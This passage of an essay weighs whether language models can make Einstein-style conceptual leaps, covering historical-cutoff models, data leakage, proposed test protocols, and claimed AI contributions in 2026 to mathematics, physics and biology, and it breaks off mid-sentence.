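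3. The testers tell the system which unsolved problems of the period to work on, without pointing out facts whose importance became clear only afterwards.
4. The system may ask for experimental results. The experts supply them if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them.

The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The run ends when the system reports success, presents a wrong answer as correct, or gives up.

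Einstein would have failed under these rules, because he published the wrong equations in 1913 and the run would have ended there, two years before he found the right ones. A fairer version would let a system withdraw an answer and continue. The third step also helps the system more than it seems to, because a system told to replace Newton's theory of gravity starts ahead of most physicists of 1907.

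### Machina Mirabilis and the photoelectric effect

The experiments so far have been much more modest. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), by the journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026), recounts the results from a feature in *Nature*. Hla described physical effects to the model, including the photoelectric effect, and gave it the elevator thought experiment.

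In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light of frequency $\nu$ delivers its energy in units of $h\nu$. If it takes energy $W$ to free an electron from the metal, the fastest electrons leave with

$$E_{\max} = h\nu - W.$$

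For a metal with $W$ = 2.3 electronvolts, violet light with units of 3.1 electronvolts releases electrons with up to 0.8 electronvolts of kinetic energy. Red light, with units of 1.8 electronvolts, releases no electrons, however bright it is.

One answer from Machina Mirabilis was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. Most of its other answers were failures. They imitated the language of the old texts and sounded plausible, but did not reflect how the physical effects were related.

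The answer about pulses is weak evidence of a jump. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, so the idea was available in old books. Einstein added the link between energy and frequency, and "independent pulses" doesn't explain why colour matters. Philipp Lenard's 1902 experiments showed that brightness doesn't change each electron's energy, so a model with a 1900 cutoff could learn of that result only from the prompt. The elevator is an even larger hint, because Einstein drew the equivalence principle from that same scene.

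The model's failures are likewise weak evidence of a limit. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested Hla's model (also called GPT-1900), their own TypewriterLM and several others. Two of the tests use multiple-choice questions from school science, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
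|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. This partly understates its ability, because the questions use modern English and sometimes modern facts. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, on everyday situations, in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Even so, scores this low give little reason to expect GPT-1900 to invent relativity.

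A short calculation shows how little such a failure can prove. Suppose a model this small would fail 99% of the time even if language models can in principle jump, and would always fail if they can't. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the probability of a limit only to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.99} \approx 50.3\%.$$

Hla has since trained another model of the same size, described in *GPT-1905* under the username mhla. Its training data was about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers, with a cutoff just before Einstein's papers of 1905. The data therefore covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon. Einstein built on Planck's and Lorentz's work, so this model is a much better starting point for the test. Hla's description of the model mentions no attempt to make a discovery with it.

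### talkie and the surprise of later events

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a much larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because American copyright on these works has expired.

Relativity was well known by 1930, so talkie can't take Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing's paper would be particularly useful because it introduced a new mathematical concept, and Zahavy's argument from missing senses is weakest in mathematics.

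The tests they have reported are simpler. One measures how improbable the model finds short descriptions of historical events. If the model gives a description the probability $P$, its surprise is

$$\frac{-\log_2 P}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

A description of 80 bytes with a probability of $2^{-96}$ scores 96/80, or 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues calculated this score for descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The average score rose after 1930, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

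A real cutoff should produce a rise of this kind, but the rise doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in historical models but not in Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports that surprise also rises for later years in models of older text that have no such cutoff. One of those models was trained on a collection that contained the test text. The measure is also ambiguous as evidence about discovery. If a historical model gives a later theory a fairly high probability, the model may have been close to reaching the idea, or its training data may include a later text.

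The second test asks whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can program. Levine and colleagues put a few example functions in the prompt, gave the model a new problem in the programming language Python, and counted it as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. Historical models did far worse than models trained on web text, but they improved slowly with size. The historical models' correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoder, and did so by changing a plus sign to a minus.

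The success is small, but Python did not exist in 1930, so the model must have inferred how to use the notation from the prompt. This falls far short of invention, because the examples supplied everything the solution needed.

Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie to see how much training on old text limits its performance. The twin has the same design and used the same amount of training computation, but was trained on web pages. talkie does worse than the twin on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two models do about equally well on basic language and numeracy. Machine transcription of old pages probably explains part of the remaining gap.

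A twin has been trained on texts about relativity, so it can't be used for the rediscovery test, but it can help interpret a historical model's failure. If the twin can't handle the mathematics of curved space even after training on texts that explain it, a historical model of the same size is probably too weak to work out the theory from scratch.

### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues describe historical models as free of contamination "by construction", but this is hard to achieve, and some later information got into their own model, talkie. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

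Modern text can leak into a collection of old documents because libraries sometimes record the wrong date and publishers add new introductions and footnotes to old books. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to library catalogues, which may date a journal by the year of its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1913. Such misdated volumes gave TypewriterLM information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

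Levine and colleagues found that transcription can also introduce modern facts, because the most accurate modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts them. Older software doesn't, but it garbles so many words that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. The researchers are developing their own transcription system, trained for historical documents.

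Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. For talkie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice chats. An earlier version of talkie picked up the numbered lists of modern websites from this process. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely, which is another reason to be cautious about its "pulses". Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting its practice answers to words found in a source passage from before 1913 and a short list of function words such as "the".

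How much later knowledge gets through is hard to measure. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, talkie showed some knowledge of about nine of the 1,025 events after its cutoff (0.9%). But it showed knowledge of only 53% of the events before its cutoff, so the test probably also misses some of its later knowledge. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller historical model, showed no knowledge of later events, but it showed almost none of earlier events either. Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with scale.

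Low average leakage does not make an Einstein test reliable. One paragraph about curved spacetime in an editor's preface could give a large model the central idea, and a general quiz on wars and elections would not detect it.

### The shortage of old text

A shortage of old text limits how far researchers can scale up after a small model fails. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff in 1906 would reduce the supply further. Even GPT-4, a later and stronger model than the original ChatGPT, nearly always failed to multiply two four-digit numbers in tests by Dziri's team. A historical model at or below that level would probably fail to work through the equations of general relativity even if it were given the equivalence principle.

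The available text is also a poor match for what Einstein read. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, while books make up more than 99%. TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly or entirely on English text, but Einstein, Planck and many of their colleagues published in German. An English-only model may fail because its training text lacks the papers that contained the problem. Adding text in other languages would make the training set both larger and more relevant, and Levine and colleagues plan to do so.

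Reinforcement learning on nineteenth-century exam questions could make up for some of the missing text. The questions would teach calculation without mentioning anything that happened later. A historical model trained this way could be much better at physics than one trained only on the old texts.

### Disguising the problem for a modern model

Researchers could avoid the shortage by using a modern model and keeping it from recognising the discovery. Telling it to pretend that the year is 1906 doesn't work well. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that is only indirectly related to the question.

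Changing the names works for some discoveries but not for relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two accounts reinterprets the facts. With the real names in place, it was right 87% of the time. With the names replaced, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. But it still chose correctly between relativity and Lorentz's ether theory in all 12 attempts, because it could recognise the expression

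$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2}}$$

whatever the symbols were called. The overall drop is harder to interpret. Accuracy also fell sharply on two cases that the researchers had made up, so meaningful names must help for some reason besides memory.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Panchekha tested whether a model could repeat Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. He simulated 30 years of observations of two planets and a star, removed the labels, and told ChatGPT Pro that the roughly 15,000 readings came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes, the model had found that the data looked roughly like one circular motion added to another, much as in Copernicus's system, but it had not found the ellipses. When Panchekha told it the answer, it worked for another 41 minutes and largely agreed.

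Panchekha thinks he may have made the task too hard by hiding the fact that the readings were positions on a sphere. The false cover story about the data also handicapped ChatGPT Pro, whereas Kepler knew he was looking at planets and had read Copernicus. Disguising a problem to hide its answer may also hide useful knowledge, and when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the missing answer or the missing knowledge was the cause.

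### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test of Zahavy's claim would start with a check on the model's ability. Researchers could give one copy of the model the equivalence principle, along with the other requirements Einstein had collected, and see whether it could derive the field equations. If it failed, the test would stop there, because a model that can't do the derivation is too weak for its failures to be evidence about jumps. If it succeeded, researchers would test whether an identical copy could make the jump without being given the principle.

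The training text would have to end in 1906 and include the German and French literature. Because no filter is perfect, the researchers would also need to know how much any later text that gets through affects the result. They could train a few more copies of the model with some paragraphs on relativity added. If these copies succeeded no more often than the originals, a few missed passages would be unlikely to explain a success.

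Hints in the choice of observations are harder to rule out. Collins makes this point about BACON, which found Kepler's third law in data that already fitted it. Someone choosing observations for an Einstein test today would naturally include the falling elevator and leave out Walter Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons, which in 1906 seemed to contradict special relativity. Physicists at the time had to deal with both. It would be better to give the model the whole literature, including wrong results, and ask which accepted theory most needs replacing. A test that supplies the question can't measure the ability to pose the right one. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider this a critical skill that AI for physics still lacks.

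The test should also fix the number of attempts beforehand and require the model to choose and defend its best proposal. Otherwise, a model given a million tries might write down the equivalence principle once among many bad ideas, and a grader who knows relativity would spot it immediately. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment with Vafa, suggests judging a theory by its simplicity and range as well as its accuracy. A model trained only on texts up to 1906 could apply these standards without knowing which theory physicists later accepted.

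If a historical model passed such a test even once, that would refute the claim that language models are structurally incapable of the jump. A failure would be stronger evidence for the claim the better the model had done at the derivation, but it would take several failures on different discoveries to tell us much about language models in general.

The protocol for the Einstein Test also has a forward-looking version, in which a system receives all current knowledge and has to find something new. This avoids the shortage of old text because developers can use their strongest models, and the answer can't leak into the training data because nobody has found it yet. But there is no known answer to compare with, so experts have to judge whether a result is correct and how new it is. Mullainathan has already made such a judgement about AI's disproof, in May 2026, of a conjecture by the mathematician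 Paul Erdős. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan called it a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions, but thought the system had combined ideas already in the literature and had not made a leap like Einstein's.

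## What systems in use have discovered

The forward-looking version of the Einstein Test has in effect been under way in mathematics since May 2026. AI systems have settled several famous problems whose answers no one had published. But real discoveries have no control group, and people usually helped with them, so for each result we need to ask what people supplied, what the system added, and whether the addition was an example, a proof, a method or a concept.

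### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A fine square grid gives many such pairs. If the grid spacing is 1/5 of a unit, a point away from the edges has 12 others at distance one. Four of them are five steps away along its row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Adding up every point's neighbours counts each pair twice, so a large grid has about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives each point 36 such neighbours, or about 18*n* pairs in total.

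Finer grids keep raising this multiple, but very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, he conjectured that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below

$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once *n* is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. For some fixed $\varepsilon$, there are therefore arrangements of as many points as you like that reach or exceed this number.

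Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who noted that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. The model supplied the example, working from a question and a theory that people had supplied. If Mullainathan is right that the argument also contains some small new abstractions, the model made a small conceptual contribution too.

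### A map that nobody can reverse

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. These turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map

$$(x, y) \to (x + y^2,\; y)$$

turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). It is easy to reverse, because the second number gives *y*, and subtracting $y^2$ from the first gives *x*.

Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches a small region around each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere. If a map's determinant is never zero, anyone who knows roughly where the input was can recover it exactly from the output. Under the conjecture, the output alone would be enough to recover the input.

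By July 2026, mathematicians using Anthropic's model Fable had a counterexample with three variables:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so that output doesn't identify the input. A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, for instance, $F_3 = 2 + 9/2 - 13/2 = 0$.

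The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why the formula looks like a miracle. The determinant of a map of this degree can have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and here they all cancel. The map's three polynomials, each of degree seven in three variables, have 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. A geometric explanation of why it works came only afterwards.

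Fable's example settles the conjecture for three or more variables, but the two-variable case is still open. The finished formula doesn't show how Fable arrived at it, since a lucky guess within a well-chosen family of maps would look the same on paper as a deep insight.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

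Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its stickiness (viscosity) and *f* any outside force. The second equation means the fluid doesn't compress. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had found a flow that blows up under a smooth outside force.

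*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument over credit that followed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same family of problems with a lot of help from AI. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Alpöge and Buckmaster released their own results for several related equations at the same time, much earlier than they had planned.

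Tao (2026) described their method in a post that week. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The large flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the large flow. When the ripple has grown enough to dominate, they add a finer one and repeat the process. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into twice the time of the first, and the speed can grow without limit by the end of that time.

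This strategy came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa (Tao 2026, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*). They could make it work only with a force that was not completely smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster's advance was to make the force smooth. If OpenAI's model used the same strategy, people had already published the central idea, and the model's contribution was to carry it through.

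In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force altogether. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof also follows one of the routes experts expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

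Finding a blowup has little practical use, since engineers already simulate fluids well. Its value to mathematicians lies largely in the ideas that the search produces. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that AI could solve the problem in a way that spoils it as a source of further advances. OpenAI's proof, released in both ordinary mathematical prose and the proof-checking language Lean, illustrates the difficulty. The newsletter article *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the two versions do not correspond. The Lean version establishes the result, but someone who studies the prose version may be learning a different argument.

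### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral li(*x*), predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that limits how large such errors can get. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes, and says that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. One consequence, for *x* of at least 2,657, is that the number of primes up to *x*, written π(*x*), satisfies

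$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

For one million, this allows an error of up to 550.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. It has no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted the proof.

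Alpöge also posted a short account of the discovery, from which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov needed to show that an equation has few solutions. To do this, he built another polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there *m* times over, as $(x-3)^2$ is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions *N* satisfies

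$$N \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

The limit gets tighter as the number of repeats grows. Mathematicians detect repeats by taking derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the argument does not carry over to them directly.

Alpöge writes that he had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting. He guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem, and after that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude's most striking suggestion concerned theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or 1,000 when *X* is one million. Alpöge reports tens of surprises of this kind.

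It is hard to say how much of the result to credit to Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Quanta Magazine also considers the human expertise essential, unlike in other recent AI results. This is a reasonable reading of Alpöge's account, but nobody has tried the same problem with AI and without him. The human contribution also drew partly on AI, since Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins on 6 October with a related result that OpenAI had announced. The timeline ends 41 days later.

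It is also too early to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Tao ranked the three results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them, and he put this one last. Experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine could not make sense of Alpöge's outline, and one said they took it seriously only because of the Lean code. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously. Until they do, we can say only that Claude seems to have supplied much of the proof and at least one unexpected method.

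### Four routes to new mathematics

In August, before the results on fluids and primes, Gangloff described four ways mathematicians have created new concepts and argued that current systems can do the easier half of some of them.

The reflexive route turns something people do into a mathematical object, as Turing did with the clerk who follows a rulebook. George Boole did the same with reasoning. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the word "and" becomes multiplication, since 1 × 1 = 1 and every other product of the two is 0. Gangloff thinks the hard part is noticing that an everyday practice is worth formalising. Language models have read more descriptions of human practices than any mathematician, but nothing in their training makes one practice stand out as a subject for mathematics.

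The analogical route borrows an idea from science. In the 1950s, for example, mathematicians could not tell whether certain random processes were equivalent. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai showed that some were not by using entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, which they borrowed from the physics of heat. Repeated tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while rolls of a fair four-sided die have 2 bits per roll, so the two processes are not equivalent. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that processes made of independent trials like these are always equivalent if their entropies are equal. Gangloff is fairly hopeful about this route if future systems include a world model from which they can extract such quantities.

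Problem-driven mathematics creates concepts as a by-product of solving problems. Gangloff divides it into finding a witness, such as a counterexample, and building a new theory. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but some of these equations can be solved that way. No list of examples could explain which ones. Évariste Galois explained it with a new kind of object that reorganised the subject. He attached to each equation a group, the set of ways to rearrange its solutions that preserve the relations between them.

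The last route is to connect distant fields. In 2021 a machine-learning system found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric measurements of knots. Mathematicians then worked out the theorem that explains it. Gangloff thinks machines can find links between quantities that people already know how to compute, but cannot build a connection where none exists.

The results of 2026 fit this scheme as follows.

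| Result | People supplied | AI supplied | New element | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | The question and existing theory | Arrangements with more pairs | Example | Problem-driven (witness) |
| Jacobian conjecture | The question | A map in three variables | Example | Problem-driven (witness) |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | The question, perhaps the strategy | A flow that blows up | Example with proof | Problem-driven (witness) |
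| Riemann hypothesis | The question, a simplified setting and guidance | Much of the argument | Proof, at least one method | Problem-driven, possibly a bridge |

The first three support Gangloff's observation that AI systems working on their own mostly find witnesses. The Riemann hypothesis is different because it concerns infinitely many zeros, and no example can prove it. Gangloff could answer that Alpöge directed the search, and that even a general theorem need not involve a new kind of object. Both replies are fair, but his claim then depends on a proof that nobody has yet understood.

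Gangloff offers a test that could settle the matter later. A witness tends to be long and specific to its problem, while a real concept is short and makes other results provable. Reuse is a better guide than length, since the Jacobian counterexample is a witness only three lines long. If number theorists extract a compact idea from the chain of theta lifts and use it to prove other theorems, that would be good evidence that an AI system helped to create a concept. He accepts that he would be wrong if a system proposed a new category of object whose consequences later justified it.

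### Whether a construction is already a leap

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms and definitions, so none of these results adds an axiom. They can therefore be read as very long deductions, which Zahavy says language models are increasingly good at, made within what Collins calls a closed space. But Galois's theory also follows from ordinary axioms, so if working within accepted axioms rules out a leap, hardly any human mathematics has involved one.

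On the other reading, the leap is choosing what to construct. One proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° begins by drawing a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. This line isn't part of the triangle, and no rule of logic requires drawing it, but once it is there, the rest of the proof is easy. Peirce called deductions that need such an addition "theorematic". The Jacobian map is the same sort of addition, but much harder to find.

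This second reading is right about where the difficulty lies. Deduction is mechanical only in the sense of checking a proof, not finding one. But a construction in mathematics and a new premise in physics come to be accepted in different ways. A mathematician who draws the right line can soon prove the theorem, whereas Einstein could not prove the equivalence principle from anything and had to rely on it for years before the strongest evidence arrived. The mathematical results show that AI systems can supply surprising elements that nobody gave them, but not that a system would choose a good premise and stay with it when no proof is available.

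According to Gangloff, Gowers has concluded from working with the latest models that they search more widely than any mathematician can but are worse at judging which approaches to drop. A proof checker makes up for much of that weakness by rejecting failed attempts.

### Search with a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on automatic checking. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program runs and scores each version, and the best versions go back to the model for further changes. One of its targets was the kissing number, the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The number is 6 for coins on a table and 12 for balls in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record.

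Here people decided that the answer would be an arrangement of balls and that more balls would be better. Gangloff points out that the same holds for AlphaEvolve's faster ways of multiplying matrices and for the results of an earlier system, FunSearch. The search can find a better answer of the kind people chose, but it cannot replace that kind with another. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that language models can generate useful candidates, but it provides little evidence about whether they can invent.

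Sakana AI's AI Scientist proposes its own research ideas in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, one of three papers it had produced passed peer review for a conference workshop. That paper reported that a proposed training technique did not help, which is a respectable finding but not a new principle.

### Gluons and a gap in the textbooks

Zahavy's argument is mainly about physics, which has nothing like a proof checker for its premises. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.2 had derived a new result about gluons, the particles that carry the force between quarks. Physicists predict the outcomes of gluon collisions from quantities called scattering amplitudes. A gluon's helicity is plus if its spin points along its direction of travel and minus if it points the other way. When exactly two gluons, *i* and *j*, have minus helicity,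 the first approximation to the amplitude is surprisingly simple:

$$A = \frac{\langle ij\rangle^4}{\langle 12\rangle\langle 23\rangle\cdots\langle n1\rangle}.$$

Each bracket is a number calculated from the momenta of two gluons. Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published this formula in 1986. The textbook answer was zero when only one gluon had minus helicity.

The blogger jakubkrys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, wrote a doctoral thesis on such amplitudes and has reconstructed who probably did what:

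1. The physicists noticed that the textbook argument fails when the gluons' momenta take certain special values. These values are impossible in ordinary spacetime but make sense in the mathematics. The physicists then worked out the amplitude for three, four, five and six gluons, and the expressions quickly became very long.
2. GPT-5.2 Pro helped to find an even more special case in which all four expressions become short. From these it guessed a formula for any number of gluons.
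3. Another version of GPT-5.2 spent about 12 hours on the problem and proved the formula.

This closely matches Zahavy's division of labour. Guessing a general formula from four cases is induction, and proving it is deduction. The people made the step that most resembles a jump when they doubted a result that everyone else relied on. jakubkrys had used that result for years without questioning it. When the blogger later asked Claude Opus 4.6 about the textbook argument, the model found the flaw only after a hint.

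But the model's part was far from routine. jakubkrys estimates a less than 5% chance of finding the proof without help, even after four years of research in the field. The physicists then gave a model the first paper and asked it to extend the result to gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity, and it succeeded. Both results follow from existing theories, however, and the gluon formula applies to momenta that no experiment can produce.

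Physicists disagree more sharply about a paper Steve Hsu published in *Physics Letters B*, a respected journal. The paper developed an idea from GPT-5 about possible changes to quantum mechanics. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim concluded that it was wrong. Peter Woit, in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, fears that such papers will overwhelm the field, because physics has no way to filter them out and rewards people for producing more. One reader there, Sabine, replied that "nonsense" was too harsh a word for the paper. She finds that GPT has become quite good at physics but still lacks originality. Another reader insisted that "nonsense" was accurate because the paper used a test for something other than what it claimed to show.

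The two cases involve different models and very different kinds of claim, so neither is evidence against the other. Anyone can compare the short gluon formula with the long expressions it is supposed to replace. Hsu's paper had no such check, and the journal's reviewers accepted a wrong idea written in technically fluent language.

### Hypotheses that went to the laboratory

Biology offers better tests because experiments can refute a hypothesis. Google's Co-Scientist uses several copies of a language model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against one another. As *The Socratic PAUSE* notes, laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which is one reason Zahavy's limit is still disputed.

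In Co-Scientist's best-known case, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Its top answer was that they take tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. The group had already confirmed this in experiments it had not yet published. The match is impressive, although the system had been given an earlier paper in which the group reported that these pieces of DNA use viral tails. Co-Scientist still had to infer that tails from many viruses would explain the spread across species. This inference is abduction in Peirce's sense. It counts as generating on the four-task scale because viruses, tails and species were all familiar concepts.

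Researchers select which predictions to test, so a confirmed prediction partly reflects their judgement. It also does not show how many of the untested predictions would have failed.

None of these systems is known to have proposed a new physical principle that experiments later confirmed. Zahavy would expect this, but so far it is weak evidence for his view. The best-known confirmation of general relativity came years after the theory was published, and models that can do serious physics research have existed for a much shorter time. A good principle proposed this year might still be untested, possibly in a paper that nobody has taken seriously.

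### What the published record leaves out

Companies announce their successes but rarely say how often they failed. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. That would be a success rate of 38% if its models had attempted 1,000 problems, but less than 0.4% if they had attempted 100,000. Either would be a remarkable achievement, but the lower rate would suggest that the models find new constructions much less reliably.

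Human help is just as hard to measure. OpenAI did not release the conversations behind the gluon formula, so jakubkrys could only guess how much the physicists had steered the model. In ordinary mathematical papers, the AI's help may be hidden instead. About half of new papers disclose some use of AI, and Quanta Magazine reports that the true share is probably much higher, so some ideas that readers credit to people may have come from a model. A laboratory could learn more about the effect of human help by giving the same problem to several copies of a system, some with an expert's hints and some without.

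Outsiders also can't check what a model has read. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes a statement by the third author of a human-written paper related to the Jacobian problem. An unfinished draft had been public since January 2025 without this author's knowledge, and the author believes that AI models took it in about 18 months later, which would be July 2026, the month the counterexample became widely known. The statement doesn't show that Fable had read the draft or that the draft contained the key idea. But only Anthropic could rule out that Fable had read it, just as only OpenAI can know for certain whether Buckmaster's prompts reached its model.

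## What a limit would mean for forecasts

If Zahavy is right and no language model will ever supply a new premise, then a forecast that language models will produce the next theory of gravity is wrong. Forecasts about automated programming, hacking or bookkeeping would hardly change, because people do that work with premises they already have. The effect on forecasts about AI research is harder to judge, and it matters because the earliest dates for superhuman AI assume that AI systems will soon do most of that research.

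How much a limit would matter there depends on how much of the work needs a new premise. Let $s$ be the share of a project's time that goes into steps only people can do, and suppose AI does the rest $k$ times as fast as people. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

If $s$ is 10% and $k$ is 100, the factor is about 9. Even infinitely fast AI can't raise it above $1/s$, which is 10. Under a strict limit, AI research could still go much faster than it does today, but the speed-up would eventually stop growing.

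### How an ability can appear suddenly

Most long tasks need no new premise, only many correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For a 50-step task:

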